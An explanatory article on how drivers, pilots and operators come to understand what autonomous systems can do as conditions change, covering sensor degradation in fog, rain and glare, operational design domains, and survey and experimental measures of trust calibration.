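# How users come to understand what an autonomous system can do in changing conditions

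## Autonomous systems and how their abilities change with conditions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts for some period without step-by-step human instruction. The term covers driverless taxis and inspection drones, as well as systems that a person supervises the whole time, like a car that steers and brakes itself on a motorway while the driver remains responsible. The user is the person who relies on the system, supervises it or sends it out, such as a driver, pilot, robot operator or military commander.

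Users rarely build the systems they use, so they have to form expectations of what those systems can do. With an ordinary tool, they soon learn this from experience, but it is harder with an autonomous system because its abilities change with light, weather, terrain and interference, sometimes within minutes.

### From supervised to unsupervised operation

The best-known scale of automation is for driving. Standard J3016, from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels. At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving, and at levels 1 and 2 the system steers, controls speed or does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the system drives by itself in stated conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4 it drives in its stated conditions without needing the driver to take over, and at level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

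Many modern aircraft can complete almost an entire flight without a pilot touching the controls, and some can land on the pitching deck of an aircraft carrier. Costello and Xu (2021), in *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, class this as automation because the pilot in command remains responsible. They call behaviour autonomous only when a system can respond to situations it was not explicitly programmed to handle. This distinction matters more to a certifying authority than to the user, who in both cases has to judge when to let the system operate without intervening.

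People's roles vary even more outside transport. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven systems and the role of people in each. In a hospital triage system, the software proposes diagnoses and investigations, and a clinician decides. In a French army exercise, operators inside one vehicle coordinate several robots in the field. A household robot lets residents define new behaviours, so they are something between users and programmers. Software agents' abilities also change with conditions, though the relevant conditions are the kind and length of the task rather than the weather.

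### Leaving the domain, degrading inside it, and failing

A system's operational design domain is the set of operating conditions in which its maker states that it should work. For a car, these might be motorways, daylight, speeds up to a given limit and no more than moderate rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites two international standards for testing automated driving, ISO 34502 and ISO 34503, which list weather, visibility and the state of the road surface among the elements used to describe an operational design domain.

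Three situations are easy to confuse here:

- **Leaving the domain.** Conditions pass a stated limit, for instance when a car designed for moderate rain drives into a cloudburst. The sensors may go on working tolerably for a while. What has lapsed is the maker's claim that they will.
- **A degraded state.** The system still runs but senses or performs worse than in its nominal conditions. This can happen well inside the domain: mud on a sensor cover on a dry, bright afternoon is enough.
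- **Failure.** Some intended behaviour ends, as when a sensor stops delivering data or a car does not brake for a pedestrian. It can happen in perfect weather.

Engineers use two safety standards to separate the causes, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) relates both to cameras, lidar and radar. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which a fault (an abnormal condition in a part) leads to an error (a wrong value), which may lead to a failure. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the design is insufficient for the situation. Weather falls under ISO 21448, so a lidar in fog is in good working order and will pass a self-test for broken parts.

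Farrell and colleagues describe robustness as the ability to continue functioning, possibly at a lower level of service, after a fault or an incorrect input. On that view, a degraded state is often a design success because the system would otherwise have stopped. But the user may not know that the level of service has dropped.

Drivers also can't easily tell where the edge of the domain is. Lee (2026) observes in *Reading the Fog* that developers normally specify it as a nominal limit, such as a class of visibility, rather than as a quantity the vehicle computes while driving. Rain intensity is hard to control even in purpose-built facilities. Xia and colleagues cite calibration results from CARISSMA, a German test centre, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced measured averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. A driver whose manual permits "moderate rain" has no gauge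 to measure how hard it is raining.

### What conditions do to cameras

A camera depends on external light. Low sun or oncoming headlights saturate part of the image, so the pixels there all record the maximum value and detail is lost. Light scattered inside the lens also reduces contrast in the rest of the image. In darkness, the sensor collects few photons in each exposure, so random variation makes up a larger share of the signal. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Possenti and colleagues also describe condensation and raindrops on the lens, which blur or block part of the view and often clear on their own.

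Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and a camera and scatter other light into it, so the object's contrast falls exponentially with distance. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses the common definition of visibility as the distance at which an object's contrast has dropped to 5% of its clear-air value.

The practical cost depends on the software behind the lens, and it can be severe. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compares camera and radar input to a model that describes road scenes. Its measure of detection is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real objects that the model finds with the share of its reported objects that are real. With the camera, the score fell to 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and the rate of hallucination, that is, of reporting things that were not there, exceeded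 90%. This is a research model and the figures say little about any particular car on sale. The form of the breakdown is still instructive. A user might expect a blinded camera to report nothing, and this one reported a great deal. (Glare, fog and airborne dust are also the conditions at issue in a US investigation of Tesla's camera-based driving system.)

### Lidar in fog and rain

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, and many such measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works equally well in the dark, but water droplets affect its performance.

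In *FogDrive*, the power a lidar receives from an object falls in proportion to exp(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object, α is how strongly the fog weakens light per metre, and the factor 2 accounts for the journey out and back. At the visibility distance, 5% of the light remains after one pass through the fog. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, an object 50 m away therefore returns roughly 5% of 5%, or 1/400, of the light it would return in clear air. Droplets close to the sensor also scatter some of the light back early, and where this echo is stronger than the one from the object, the lidar records a point in mid-air.

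Lee measured heavy fog on a closed track in South Korea with roof-mounted lidars that the manufacturer rated at up to 200 m. He estimated a usable range of about 17 to 19 m from the way the fog's own echoes faded. His conversion needs correcting because it uses the constant 3.912 for a 5% contrast threshold, when that constant corresponds to a 2% threshold. The constant for 5% is about 3.0, which gives a range of about 14 m in the same fog. Both estimates are less than a tenth of the rated range.

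Rain weakens the signal less than fog does because raindrops are larger. *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* (Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues, 2023) gives an average diameter of 1 mm for raindrops and 10 μm for fog droplets. At those sizes, the same amount of water blocks a hundred times as much area when it is fog. The paper's measurements and simulations both showed more degradation in fog than in rain. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard formula in which the loss grows with the rain rate to the power 0.67. In heavy rain of 16 mm per hour, the loss is about 7 decibels per kilometre, so a pulse loses around 15% of its power travelling to a target 50 m away and back.

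Tests confirm that light rain reduces lidar detection only slightly and heavier rain reduces it more, though less regularly than the formula suggests. In a test reported by Driving Vision News, three lidars faced painted boards at 50, 58 and 66 m. For all three, the probability of detection began to drop at about 10 mm of rain per hour, but in heavier rain their results differed considerably. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* reports a road test in rain of 10 to 40 mm per hour and in fog with visibility of 50 to 150 m. Detection worsened with heavier rain, thicker fog and greater distance. Tests of this type typically fix the distance and vary the rain, so they give a detection rate at a particular distance, such as 66 m. A full curve of maximum range against rain rate usually has to come from a model.

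Results at 80 or 98 mm of rain per hour describe extreme conditions. Average European rain falls at around 5 mm per hour, according to Driving Vision News, and *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) classes anything above 50 mm per hour as violent and rare even in the tropics.

Testing lidar in artificial rain has its own problems. In *LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of lidar models, most of the lidars detected the sprinkler water as vertical pillars. Xia and colleagues review an experiment in which the number of points on a target fell as the rain got heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm per hour, apparently because the facility had switched nozzles and so changed the drops. In another experiment they review, the echoes weakened but the number of points hardly changed.

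Water on the sensor matters as well as water in the air. Drops on a lidar's outer surface cause missing and weaker points. Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* that the size of this effect depends heavily on the surface material. Two cars with the same lidar behind different covers may therefore perform differently in the same rain.

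Sources disagree about which lidar wavelength is less sensitive to fog, and a buyer could not settle the question from a data sheet. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a literature review, describes 1550 nm lidar as less sensitive than the cheaper 905 nm type, while Haider and colleagues cite work that found the opposite. Laser power may explain part of the disagreement, since eye-safety limits permit a stronger beam at 1550 nm, but water absorbs more light at that wavelength.

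### Radar and satellite navigation

Automotive radar operates at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 3.9 mm. Fog droplets are several hundred times smaller than that and barely disturb the wave. Raindrops are closer to it in size and disturb it somewhat. This is consistent with calculations by Weihmayr and colleagues, in which fog weakens the lidar signal far more than the radar signal, whereas rain weakens the radar signal slightly more in relative terms. They also took measurements with a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 m, in rain of 16 and 98 mm per hour and in fog with visibility of 20 and 6 m. In the heavier rain, the radar registered more points than expected out to 15 m, which they attributed to the rain.

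Radar is therefore the sensor usually used to cope with bad weather. In the scene-description study above, both radar versions had steady but not high F1 scores, which stayed above 0.44 in every condition, including the fog that reduced the camera's score to 0.04. Radar also has problems that cameras don't. Possenti and colleagues list dirt on the cover, which weakens the signal, and reflections off surrounding surfaces, which create ghost targets where there is no obstacle.

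Radar's larger limitation is its resolution. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. An antenna 10 cm wide produces a beam about 2.2 degrees wide, which spreads to nearly 4 m at a distance of 100 m, wider than a traffic lane. Radar of that size can detect an object ahead and measure how fast it is approaching, but it has difficulty distinguishing a pedestrian from a parked van beside them. Larger antenna arrays narrow the beam, but they cost more and take up more space.

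Satellite navigation is vulnerable to interference. The satellites orbit some 20,000 km up and transmit with modest power, so their signals reach the ground fainter than the receiver's own electronic noise, and the receiver can recover them only because the code they carry is known in advance. A jammer 2 km away, transmitting on the same frequency, is ten thousand times closer than the satellite, so by the inverse-square law each watt it transmits arrives a hundred million times stronger. The receiver can then no longer determine its position, and the vehicle falls back on motion sensors, whose error grows with time. Spoofing, in which an attacker transmits imitation signals, is worse for the user because the receiver keeps reporting a position that is false.

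Whether losing satellite signals counts as leaving the domain depends on the system. The loss may end a delivery drone's mission, but Farrell and colleagues' cases include a drone that inspects underground mines and a vehicle that follows pipes along the seabed, neither of which can rely on satellite signals. Martini concludes more generally in *Defining sensing requirements* that different combinations of scene and hazard require different sets of sensors.

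### Why one range figure misleads

Product descriptions tend to reduce a sensor's performance to one number. A "range of 160 m" usually means that a target of a certain reflectivity returns a usable signal at 160 m in clear air. Accuracy, detection and classification all vary within that range and with conditions, so the figure doesn't describe performance at shorter distances, though it is easy to read it that way.

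Lidar detection gets worse with distance because the beams leave the sensor at fixed angles, so the number of points on an object falls with the square of the distance. For example, if a lidar with a 160 m range has beams 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, about 24 points land on a pedestrian 1.8 m tall and 0.4 m wide at 50 m, six at 100 m and two at 160 m. Weihmayr and colleagues required an average of ten recurring points before they counted a pedestrian as detected by lidar. By that criterion, the lidar in this example would detect the pedestrian on a clear day only out to about 77 m.

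Classification generally needs more information than detection. Two points from a car's sensor may be enough to detect an object ahead but not to tell whether it is a person or a signpost. A car that treats every such object as a person will brake constantly.

The accuracy of distance measurements also depends on the sensor and the conditions. A single camera can only estimate depth from geometry, and with a pair of cameras the error of the estimate grows with the square of the distance. For lidar, Haider and colleagues explain that scattering in rain and fog shifts the peak of the echo, which causes an error in the measured distance. Scattering also raises background noise, which can hide weakly reflecting objects even when they are close. The boards in the three-lidar test reflected 50% of the light that reached them, but a dark winter coat may reflect much less.

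Having such figures for each condition separately would help, but the available data are often too coarse. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) treats distance and rain as separate conditions for a lidar detector and takes its rain scenes from nuScenes, a widely used public collection of driving recordings. A scene counts as rainy if its description contains the word "rain". The validation set has 24 such scenes in daylight. It does not record how hard it was raining or distinguish falling rain from a wet road, so an average over these scenes may mix drizzle and downpour.

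The same objection applies beyond sensors. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle, whose tendency to jam depends on whether it is used in a temperate forest, a swamp or a sandy desert, and on whether its user is a trained marine who clears the sand. The article concludes that one should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user. It adds that a system can misbehave predictably. An anti-radiation missile steers towards the strongest radio source in its field of view, and generally cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. A commander who knows this can avoid using it where both are present.

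### An illustrative example: stopping distance

The following figures are illustrative and describe no particular car. A car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Its system needs 0.5 s to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, and the brakes then slow it by 6 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. During the delay the car covers 30 × 0.5 = 15 m. Braking takes 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m. The total is 90 m.

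If the car detects a stationary obstacle at 160 m, it stops with 70 m to spare. If fog cuts the detection distance to 70 m, the car travels 15 m before it starts braking, which leaves only 55 m, and it hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

Setting d to 70 gives v² + 6v − 840 = 0, so the highest safe speed at 70 m is v ≈ 26 m/s, or 94 km/h. The table repeats the calculation for other distances. The last column assumes a wet road on which the car can brake at only 4 m/s², since bad weather tends to reduce grip and sensing together.

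| Distance at which the car detects the obstacle | Highest safe speed, braking at 6 m/s² | Highest safe speed, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 160 m | 41 m/s (147 km/h) | 34 m/s (122 km/h) |
| 90 m | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| 70 m | 26 m/s (94 km/h) | 22 m/s (78 km/h) |
| 50 m | 22 m/s (78 km/h) | 18 m/s (65 km/h) |
| 18 m | 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 10 m/s (37 km/h) |

When the detection distance falls from 160 to 70 m, the car only has to slow from 30 to 26 m/s to be safe again on a dry road. This correction is small, but a person or the system must detect that it is needed. At 18 m, close to Lee's estimate for heavy fog, a car that kept to 30 m/s would have 3 m left for braking and would hit the obstacle at almost full speed.

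### The same behaviour until it fails

A driver cannot easily tell whether the car can detect an obstacle at 160 m or only at 70 m. In either case, the car keeps the set speed, and it stays in its lane because the markings it follows are close by. The shorter range does not affect the ride unless something is in the road, so an hour of uneventful driving in fog may well strengthen the driver's confidence in the system, even though it was unsafe at that speed the whole time.

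Many vehicles combine several sensors and give less weight to any that have deteriorated. This keeps performance up, but Possenti and colleagues point out that it also masks the degradation and does not in itself identify the faulty sensor. The vehicle still drives smoothly while its margin for error shrinks. Lee similarly refers to silent detector failures, in which the software stops finding objects without signalling the failure.

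Costello and Xu describe flight tests of a UH-1 helicopter that flew the US Marine Corps resupply mission under autonomous control, using satellite navigation, lidar and cameras, with a safety pilot on board. On at least two occasions the system's picture of its surroundings was wrong. Once the helicopter flew dangerously close to trees, and on a later flight the pilot had to take control to keep it from hitting them. Both events came late in the programme, after the system had completed the mission in controlled and in realistic conditions. The team then made the helicopter wait before moving, to give its computers more time to process the sensor data, and saw no more problems of this kind. The pilot could see the trees, but a user who had only the system's picture to go by would have had much less reason to intervene.

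## What calibrated understanding is and how it is measured

A user has a calibrated understanding of a system when their expectations match what it does in each condition they may meet. Because a system's abilities change with conditions, expectations that are accurate in daylight may be badly wrong in fog.

The idea comes from research on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and people act on those intentions as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this sequence, and reliance is a behaviour.

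Calibrated understanding concerns the beliefs at the start of the sequence. Researchers can compare a user's beliefs about success rates with the actual rates, which they can't do with trust scores because no known success rate corresponds to a score of 5 out of 7.

### How it differs from trust, reliance, acceptance and the mental model

People tend to rely on systems they trust, but they sometimes leave a trusted system off or keep using one they distrust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot may leave it on during an engine problem because the checklist and the radio take up all their attention.

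A user can understand a system well and still have little trust in it. A driver who knows which bends a poor lane-keeping system cannot handle understands it well and has good reason not to trust it. The same driver may still leave it on through those bends at the end of a night shift, so good understanding does not guarantee sensible reliance.

Acceptance is a person's willingness to buy and use a system. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation*, drivers' preference for more assistive technology and their trust in it both grew between 2019 and 2025. Neither trend shows whether drivers now know better where the technology fails. Acceptance also differs from reliance and trust. A lorry driver whose employer requires lane centring can rely on it daily without wanting it, and someone who trusts it completely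 may turn it down because they enjoy steering.

The mental model, the user's lasting picture of how the system works and where it fails, is the hardest of these to separate from calibrated understanding. One driver can explain that the camera needs contrast between the paint and the asphalt, but has no idea how often low sun makes it fail. Another knows nothing about cameras but has noticed that the steering cuts out on the westbound commute on clear evenings. The second driver's expectations are better calibrated for that road, but the first driver's mental model may be more useful in a condition neither has met, such as glare off wet asphalt. Two people with the same mental model may also differ in trust, since some people trust more readily than others, and many people buy a system before they have much of a mental model of it.

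### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust matches a system's abilities, and all three apply equally to expectations.

**Calibration** is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's abilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those abilities, and it may lead to misuse, which means relying on the system where it does not work well enough. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See call trust that falls short of the system's abilities distrust, while other authors call it undertrust. It may lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Low trust in a poor system is well calibrated, so it is not undertrust.

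**Resolution** is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. It is poor when a system's ability varies widely but the user's trust hardly changes.

**Specificity** of trust has two forms, functional and temporal. With high functional specificity, a user trusts individual functions or modes to different degrees, for instance the speed control more than the steering. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's ability, including those caused by a change of situation. This is the form a driver most needs when the car enters a fog bank. When temporal specificity is low, trust reflects only long-term changes in ability.

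People seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See cite several studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially with the automation's ability while others' changed relatively little. They also report an experiment in which the automation's reliability was constant. Surprisingly, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation, detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. If so, screening them out would be a poor way to prevent misuse.

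### Comparing expectation and performance condition by condition

Let c stand for a condition such as rain, p(c) for the share of occasions on which the system succeeds in that condition, and b(c) for the share that the user expects. The user's error is

e(c) = b(c) − p(c)

A positive error means that the user overestimates the system, and a negative error means that they underestimate it. Their understanding is calibrated if e(c) is close to zero in every condition they are likely to meet. If w(c) is the share of use that takes place in condition c, the average error is

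Σ w(c) · e(c)

This average can be zero even when some of the individual errors are large.

The following example is illustrative. A car succeeds if it deals with a situation that calls for a response, such as a bend or a slower car ahead, without the driver's help. These situations occur evenly throughout the driving. The car succeeds in 99% of them in clear weather, 95% in rain and 75% in glare, so its overall success rate is

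0.85 × 99% + 0.10 × 95% + 0.05 × 75% = 97.4%

The driver has learned this overall figure and expects it everywhere.

| Condition | Share of driving | Actual success | Expected success | Error (points) | Actual failures per 1,000 situations | Failures the driver expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 85% | 99% | 97.4% | −1.6 | 8.5 | 22.1 |
| Rain | 10% | 95% | 97.4% | +2.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
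| Glare | 5% | 75% | 97.4% | +22.4 | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| All | 100% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

The driver is right on average but about 22 percentage points too confident in glare. Glare makes up only a twentieth of the driving but accounts for almost half of all failures, and the driver expects about a tenth of the failures that occur there. In Lee and See's terms, the driver's expectations have no resolution.

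A second driver underestimates the system's success rate by 10 points in every condition, expecting 89%, 85% and 65%. Ignoring sign, this driver's average error is 10 points, compared with 2.7 for the first driver. But suppose both use the system wherever they expect it to succeed at least 80% of the time. The second driver then uses it in clear weather and rain but drives manually in glare, as someone who knew the true figures would. The first driver uses it in glare as well. An average error, even one that ignores signs, can therefore be smaller for the user who makes worse decisions.

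*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as exact correspondence with a system's capabilities and performance. Users don't need that much precision. An error matters when it changes what the user decides, so conditions should be divided finely enough to reveal such errors. A driver who correctly expects 95% reliability in "rain" may still be far too confident in a cloudburst. If they would drive manually in a cloudburst once they knew the system's reliability there, it should count as a separate condition.

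Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, observe that researchers more often assess the balance between trust and capability than quantify it, and argue that assessment gives more insight into how, why and when people use automation. That may well be true for explaining behaviour, but a judgement that a driver's trust is "broadly appropriate" could easily miss an error confined to 5% of their driving.

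### How studies measure the match

A full measurement would need both b(c) and p(c) for the same conditions. Surveys of car owners usually have neither. They test whether owners know manufacturers' stated limits. The answers can show that a driver regards glare as a problem, but not whether the driver expects the system to fail in glare 5% or 25% of the time.

Most of these surveys concern two functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows to keep a gap behind the car in front. Lane keeping assistance steers to help keep the car in its lane, and lane centring does so continuously.

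#### Questionnaires

Knowledge questionnaires are cheap and can cover many conditions, but a score that counts only correctly identified capabilities would give full marks to a driver who believes that the car can do everything. *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2021) therefore used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is the ability to tell true capabilities from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Response bias is a general tendency to answer that the system can, or cannot, do something. Drivers answered 51 items about adaptive cruise control and 38 about lane keeping, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. The study scored owners' answers against the manual for their own vehicle, supplemented by common limitations that the manual omitted.

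Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, used 28 true/false items and a four-step confidence rating. They divided each driver's confidence, as a percentage of the maximum, by the percentage of correct answers. A result near 1 is supposed to mean that confidence matches understanding.

Guessing skews this index because it produces about 50% correct answers on its own. If a driver knows 30% of the answers with high confidence and guesses the rest with no confidence, about 65% of their answers will be correct (the 30% they know and half of the remaining 70%), but their confidence score will be 30%. The index is then 0.46, which suggests serious underconfidence even though the driver is confident about exactly the answers they know. The index also averages over all items, so confidence about one limit can offset doubt about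 another.

Trust questionnaires measure less directly how well a user's understanding matches what the system can do. A typical item, "I can trust the system", doesn't specify any conditions, so a driver who is wary only in glare and one who has never thought about glare may give the same answer. Walker and colleagues add that methods for quantifying trust often lack objectivity, reliability and validity.

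#### Prediction tasks

A prediction task, in which users state what the system will do in a described situation, comes closest to asking for b(c). Manser, Campbell and colleagues, in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, gave such questions to 48 drivers who used simulated level 3 and level 4 systems. The drives included dirty lane markings, old markings beside new ones, a motorcycle ahead, and a car that pulled in and slowed suddenly. The level 3 car wandered in its lane where the markings were poor and followed the motorcycle too closely, while the level 4 car handled all of these situations. Participants' mental models were more accurate for the level 4 system, regardless of how often they had used either system.

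This result may partly reflect the systems themselves. A driver has to remember only one thing about a car that handles every situation, but needs a separate expectation for each situation if the car handles only some. Multiple-choice answers also record which behaviour a driver predicts but not how often the driver expects it. A driver who predicts correctly at a desk may not recognise the same situation on the road.

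#### Reliance behaviour

Researchers can also observe when people leave the task to the system and when they take it back. DeGuzman and Donmez describe a 2018 test-track study in which Victor and colleagues had drivers use adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together. The system could not respond to an inflatable car standing in the lane. The drivers had received training on the system's limitations and saw the obstacle before impact, yet 28% did not take over in time.

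This behaviour alone does not show what the drivers believed. They might have forgotten the limitation, reacted too slowly or expected the car to brake. Victor and colleagues interviewed them afterwards and found that many of those who crashed had trusted or expected the system to handle the situation. Behaviour can also make drivers seem to understand a system better than they do. A driver who takes over in heavy rain may dislike the noise of the wipers and want something to do, but a researcher who recorded only the takeover would conclude that the driver knew the system's limits.

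#### Eye movements

Researchers can record a driver's gaze continuously without interrupting the driver. In a simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, summarised by DeGuzman and Donmez, some drivers received an introduction that played down the system's limitations. These drivers reported more trust and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the road. Across the experiment, drivers with higher trust looked more at a secondary task and less at the road.

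Gaze shows where people look, and researchers have to infer the reason. A driver may look away because they overestimate the system, because they are bored, or because the road is empty and they have correctly judged that little can go wrong. DeGuzman and Donmez also cite recordings of everyday driving by Noble and colleagues, in which drivers were five times as likely to browse on their phones when both functions were active as when neither was. Part of that difference could arise because drivers switch the functions on where driving is easy. A driver can also stare at the road without noticing that the markings have faded. (Whether people know what the system is doing at a given moment is a matter of situational awareness, which needs its own measures.)

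Researchers learn more from drivers' gaze and takeovers when they record them separately for each condition. If drivers look at the road as little in glare as in clear weather, they are probably not adjusting to the system's lower ability in glare, whatever their average level of trust.

### What owners believe about their systems' limits

In surveys, owners consistently know what their systems are for but are much less sure where the systems fail. DeGuzman and Donmez surveyed 102 owners of vehicles with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, and 262 drivers who had never used either, in the United States and Canada between April 2020 and January 2021. Their score rewarded confident correct answers and penalised confident wrong ones. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have given a score of 50%. Owners scored 55.7% for adaptive cruise control and 55.9% for lane keeping, and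 non-owners scored 53.3% and 54.5%.

Owners were not significantly better than non-owners at telling true capabilities from false ones. For adaptive cruise control, sensitivity was 0.62 for owners and 0.59 for non-owners, and for lane keeping it was 0.64 in both groups. But for both functions, owners had a stronger bias towards answering that the system could do what the item described.

Participants' mistakes were mostly overestimates of the system, the more dangerous kind of error. DeGuzman and Donmez separated items on which a wrong answer would mean overestimating the system from those on which it would mean underestimating it. Participants got 39–45% of the overestimation items wrong, depending on the group and function, and less than 25% of the underestimation items. Their average confidence in wrong answers was between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7. Many thought that lane keeping would have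 no difficulty in glare, although it depends on a camera, and 37% of owners believed that it would steer around hazards.

DeGuzman and Donmez found that among non-owners, who had never used the driver assistance systems, those who knew more about them trusted them less. They found no such association among owners, but caution that the sample of lane-keeping owners was too small to detect an effect of the size they saw in non-owners. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, says the wider evidence is mixed on whether knowing a system's limitations affects trust and reliance.

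Mason and colleagues' survey is newer and much larger, with 3,466 US respondents. It included 1,177 people who had bought their main vehicle new and 1,090 who had bought it used. Both groups correctly answered about 65% of the items on adaptive cruise control and 67% of those on lane centring. Allowing for guesses, these scores are consistent with knowing roughly a third of the answers. New-car buyers rated their own understanding higher than used-car buyers did but scored no better, so self-ratings are evidently a poor substitute for tests. For adaptive cruise control, 44% of new-car buyers chose the top rating, against 38% of used-car buyers.

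In the same survey, 79% of both groups agreed that they could trust adaptive cruise control, and 88% agreed that it was useful. Only 12% of those who bought new and 6% of those who bought used could recall a seller explaining when it might not work as expected.

The sample came from an online platform that pays people to complete surveys, and it underrepresents older drivers and people without a college education. Mason and colleagues removed 254 respondents who were unfamiliar with the functions, so the scores may somewhat overstate drivers' understanding.

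Some owners don't know which functions their cars have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners and lessees of recent models that a published catalogue listed as having both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard equipment. Of these, 17.1% wrongly believed that their vehicle lacked adaptive cruise control and 29.4% that it lacked lane keeping. Checking against the catalogue is more reliable than asking owners alone. But because every vehicle in the sample had both functions, the survey could not identify people who think their car has a function it lacks, which is arguably the more dangerous mistake.

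Some regular users of more capable systems have been willing to rely on them more than their manuals allow. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 600 users of General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist, and Tesla's Autopilot, all of which require the driver to supervise. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving. These figures measure comfort and do not show how often users expected the system to fail. Differences in design, product names and who buys each brand may all contribute to the gap between systems.

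These surveys can't show whether understanding has improved over the years. DeGuzman and Donmez cite a 2008 survey in which 72% of drivers were unaware of the limitations of their adaptive cruise control, but the questions, the cars and the people who bought them were all different.

### Counting experience by situations instead of distance

Owners knew no more about the system's limits than non-owners, which is puzzling because one would expect them to learn those limits through use. Walker and colleagues offer a possible explanation, arguing that experience should be measured by the number of distinct situations in which a driver can assess the system's behaviour, rather than by hours or kilometres. By this measure, someone who has watched a car hold its lane through a thousand wide motorway curves is still inexperienced, because their mental model is based on one kind of situation.

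The worked example supports this. A driver who never uses the system in glare sees it succeed 98.6% of the time. Driving farther doesn't change this figure, but it makes the driver more certain of it. If they expect the same rate in glare, they will be almost 24 percentage points too confident, slightly worse than the driver who knew the overall average.

People who use a system repeatedly can also forget limitations they have only read about. Walker and colleagues describe an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues, in which 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control read the relevant section of the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, while limitations they had read about but not encountered dropped out of their mental models.

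Drivers can meet a condition without learning how the system handles it. A driver who meets 100 situations in the worked example will meet about five in glare, and the chance that the system handles all five is 0.75⁵, or 24%, so about one driver in four would conclude that glare is harmless. After 20 situations in glare the chance falls to 0.3%, but a driver would have to meet about 400 situations in total to get that many. An uneventful hour in fog would not count as experience in Walker and colleagues' sense, because it gives the driver no opportunity to assess the system.

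Drivers may learn little from even a visible failure if they can't tell what caused it. DeGuzman and Donmez make this point when discussing a 2016 survey of Tesla Autopilot users. In that survey, 62% of users had experienced at least one unexpected behaviour, but only 14% had experienced two or more. A driver whose car swerves once at sunset might blame the sun, the road markings or a software update.

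Some evidence suggests that ordinary use improves users' understanding. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models of ADAS Technology* found that new owners understood adaptive cruise control better after six months, largely because they had learned more about its limitations. But AAA (2022) reported that their understanding still fell short of that of a group with a very strong grasp of the technology, and that a small group of drivers had become overconfident.

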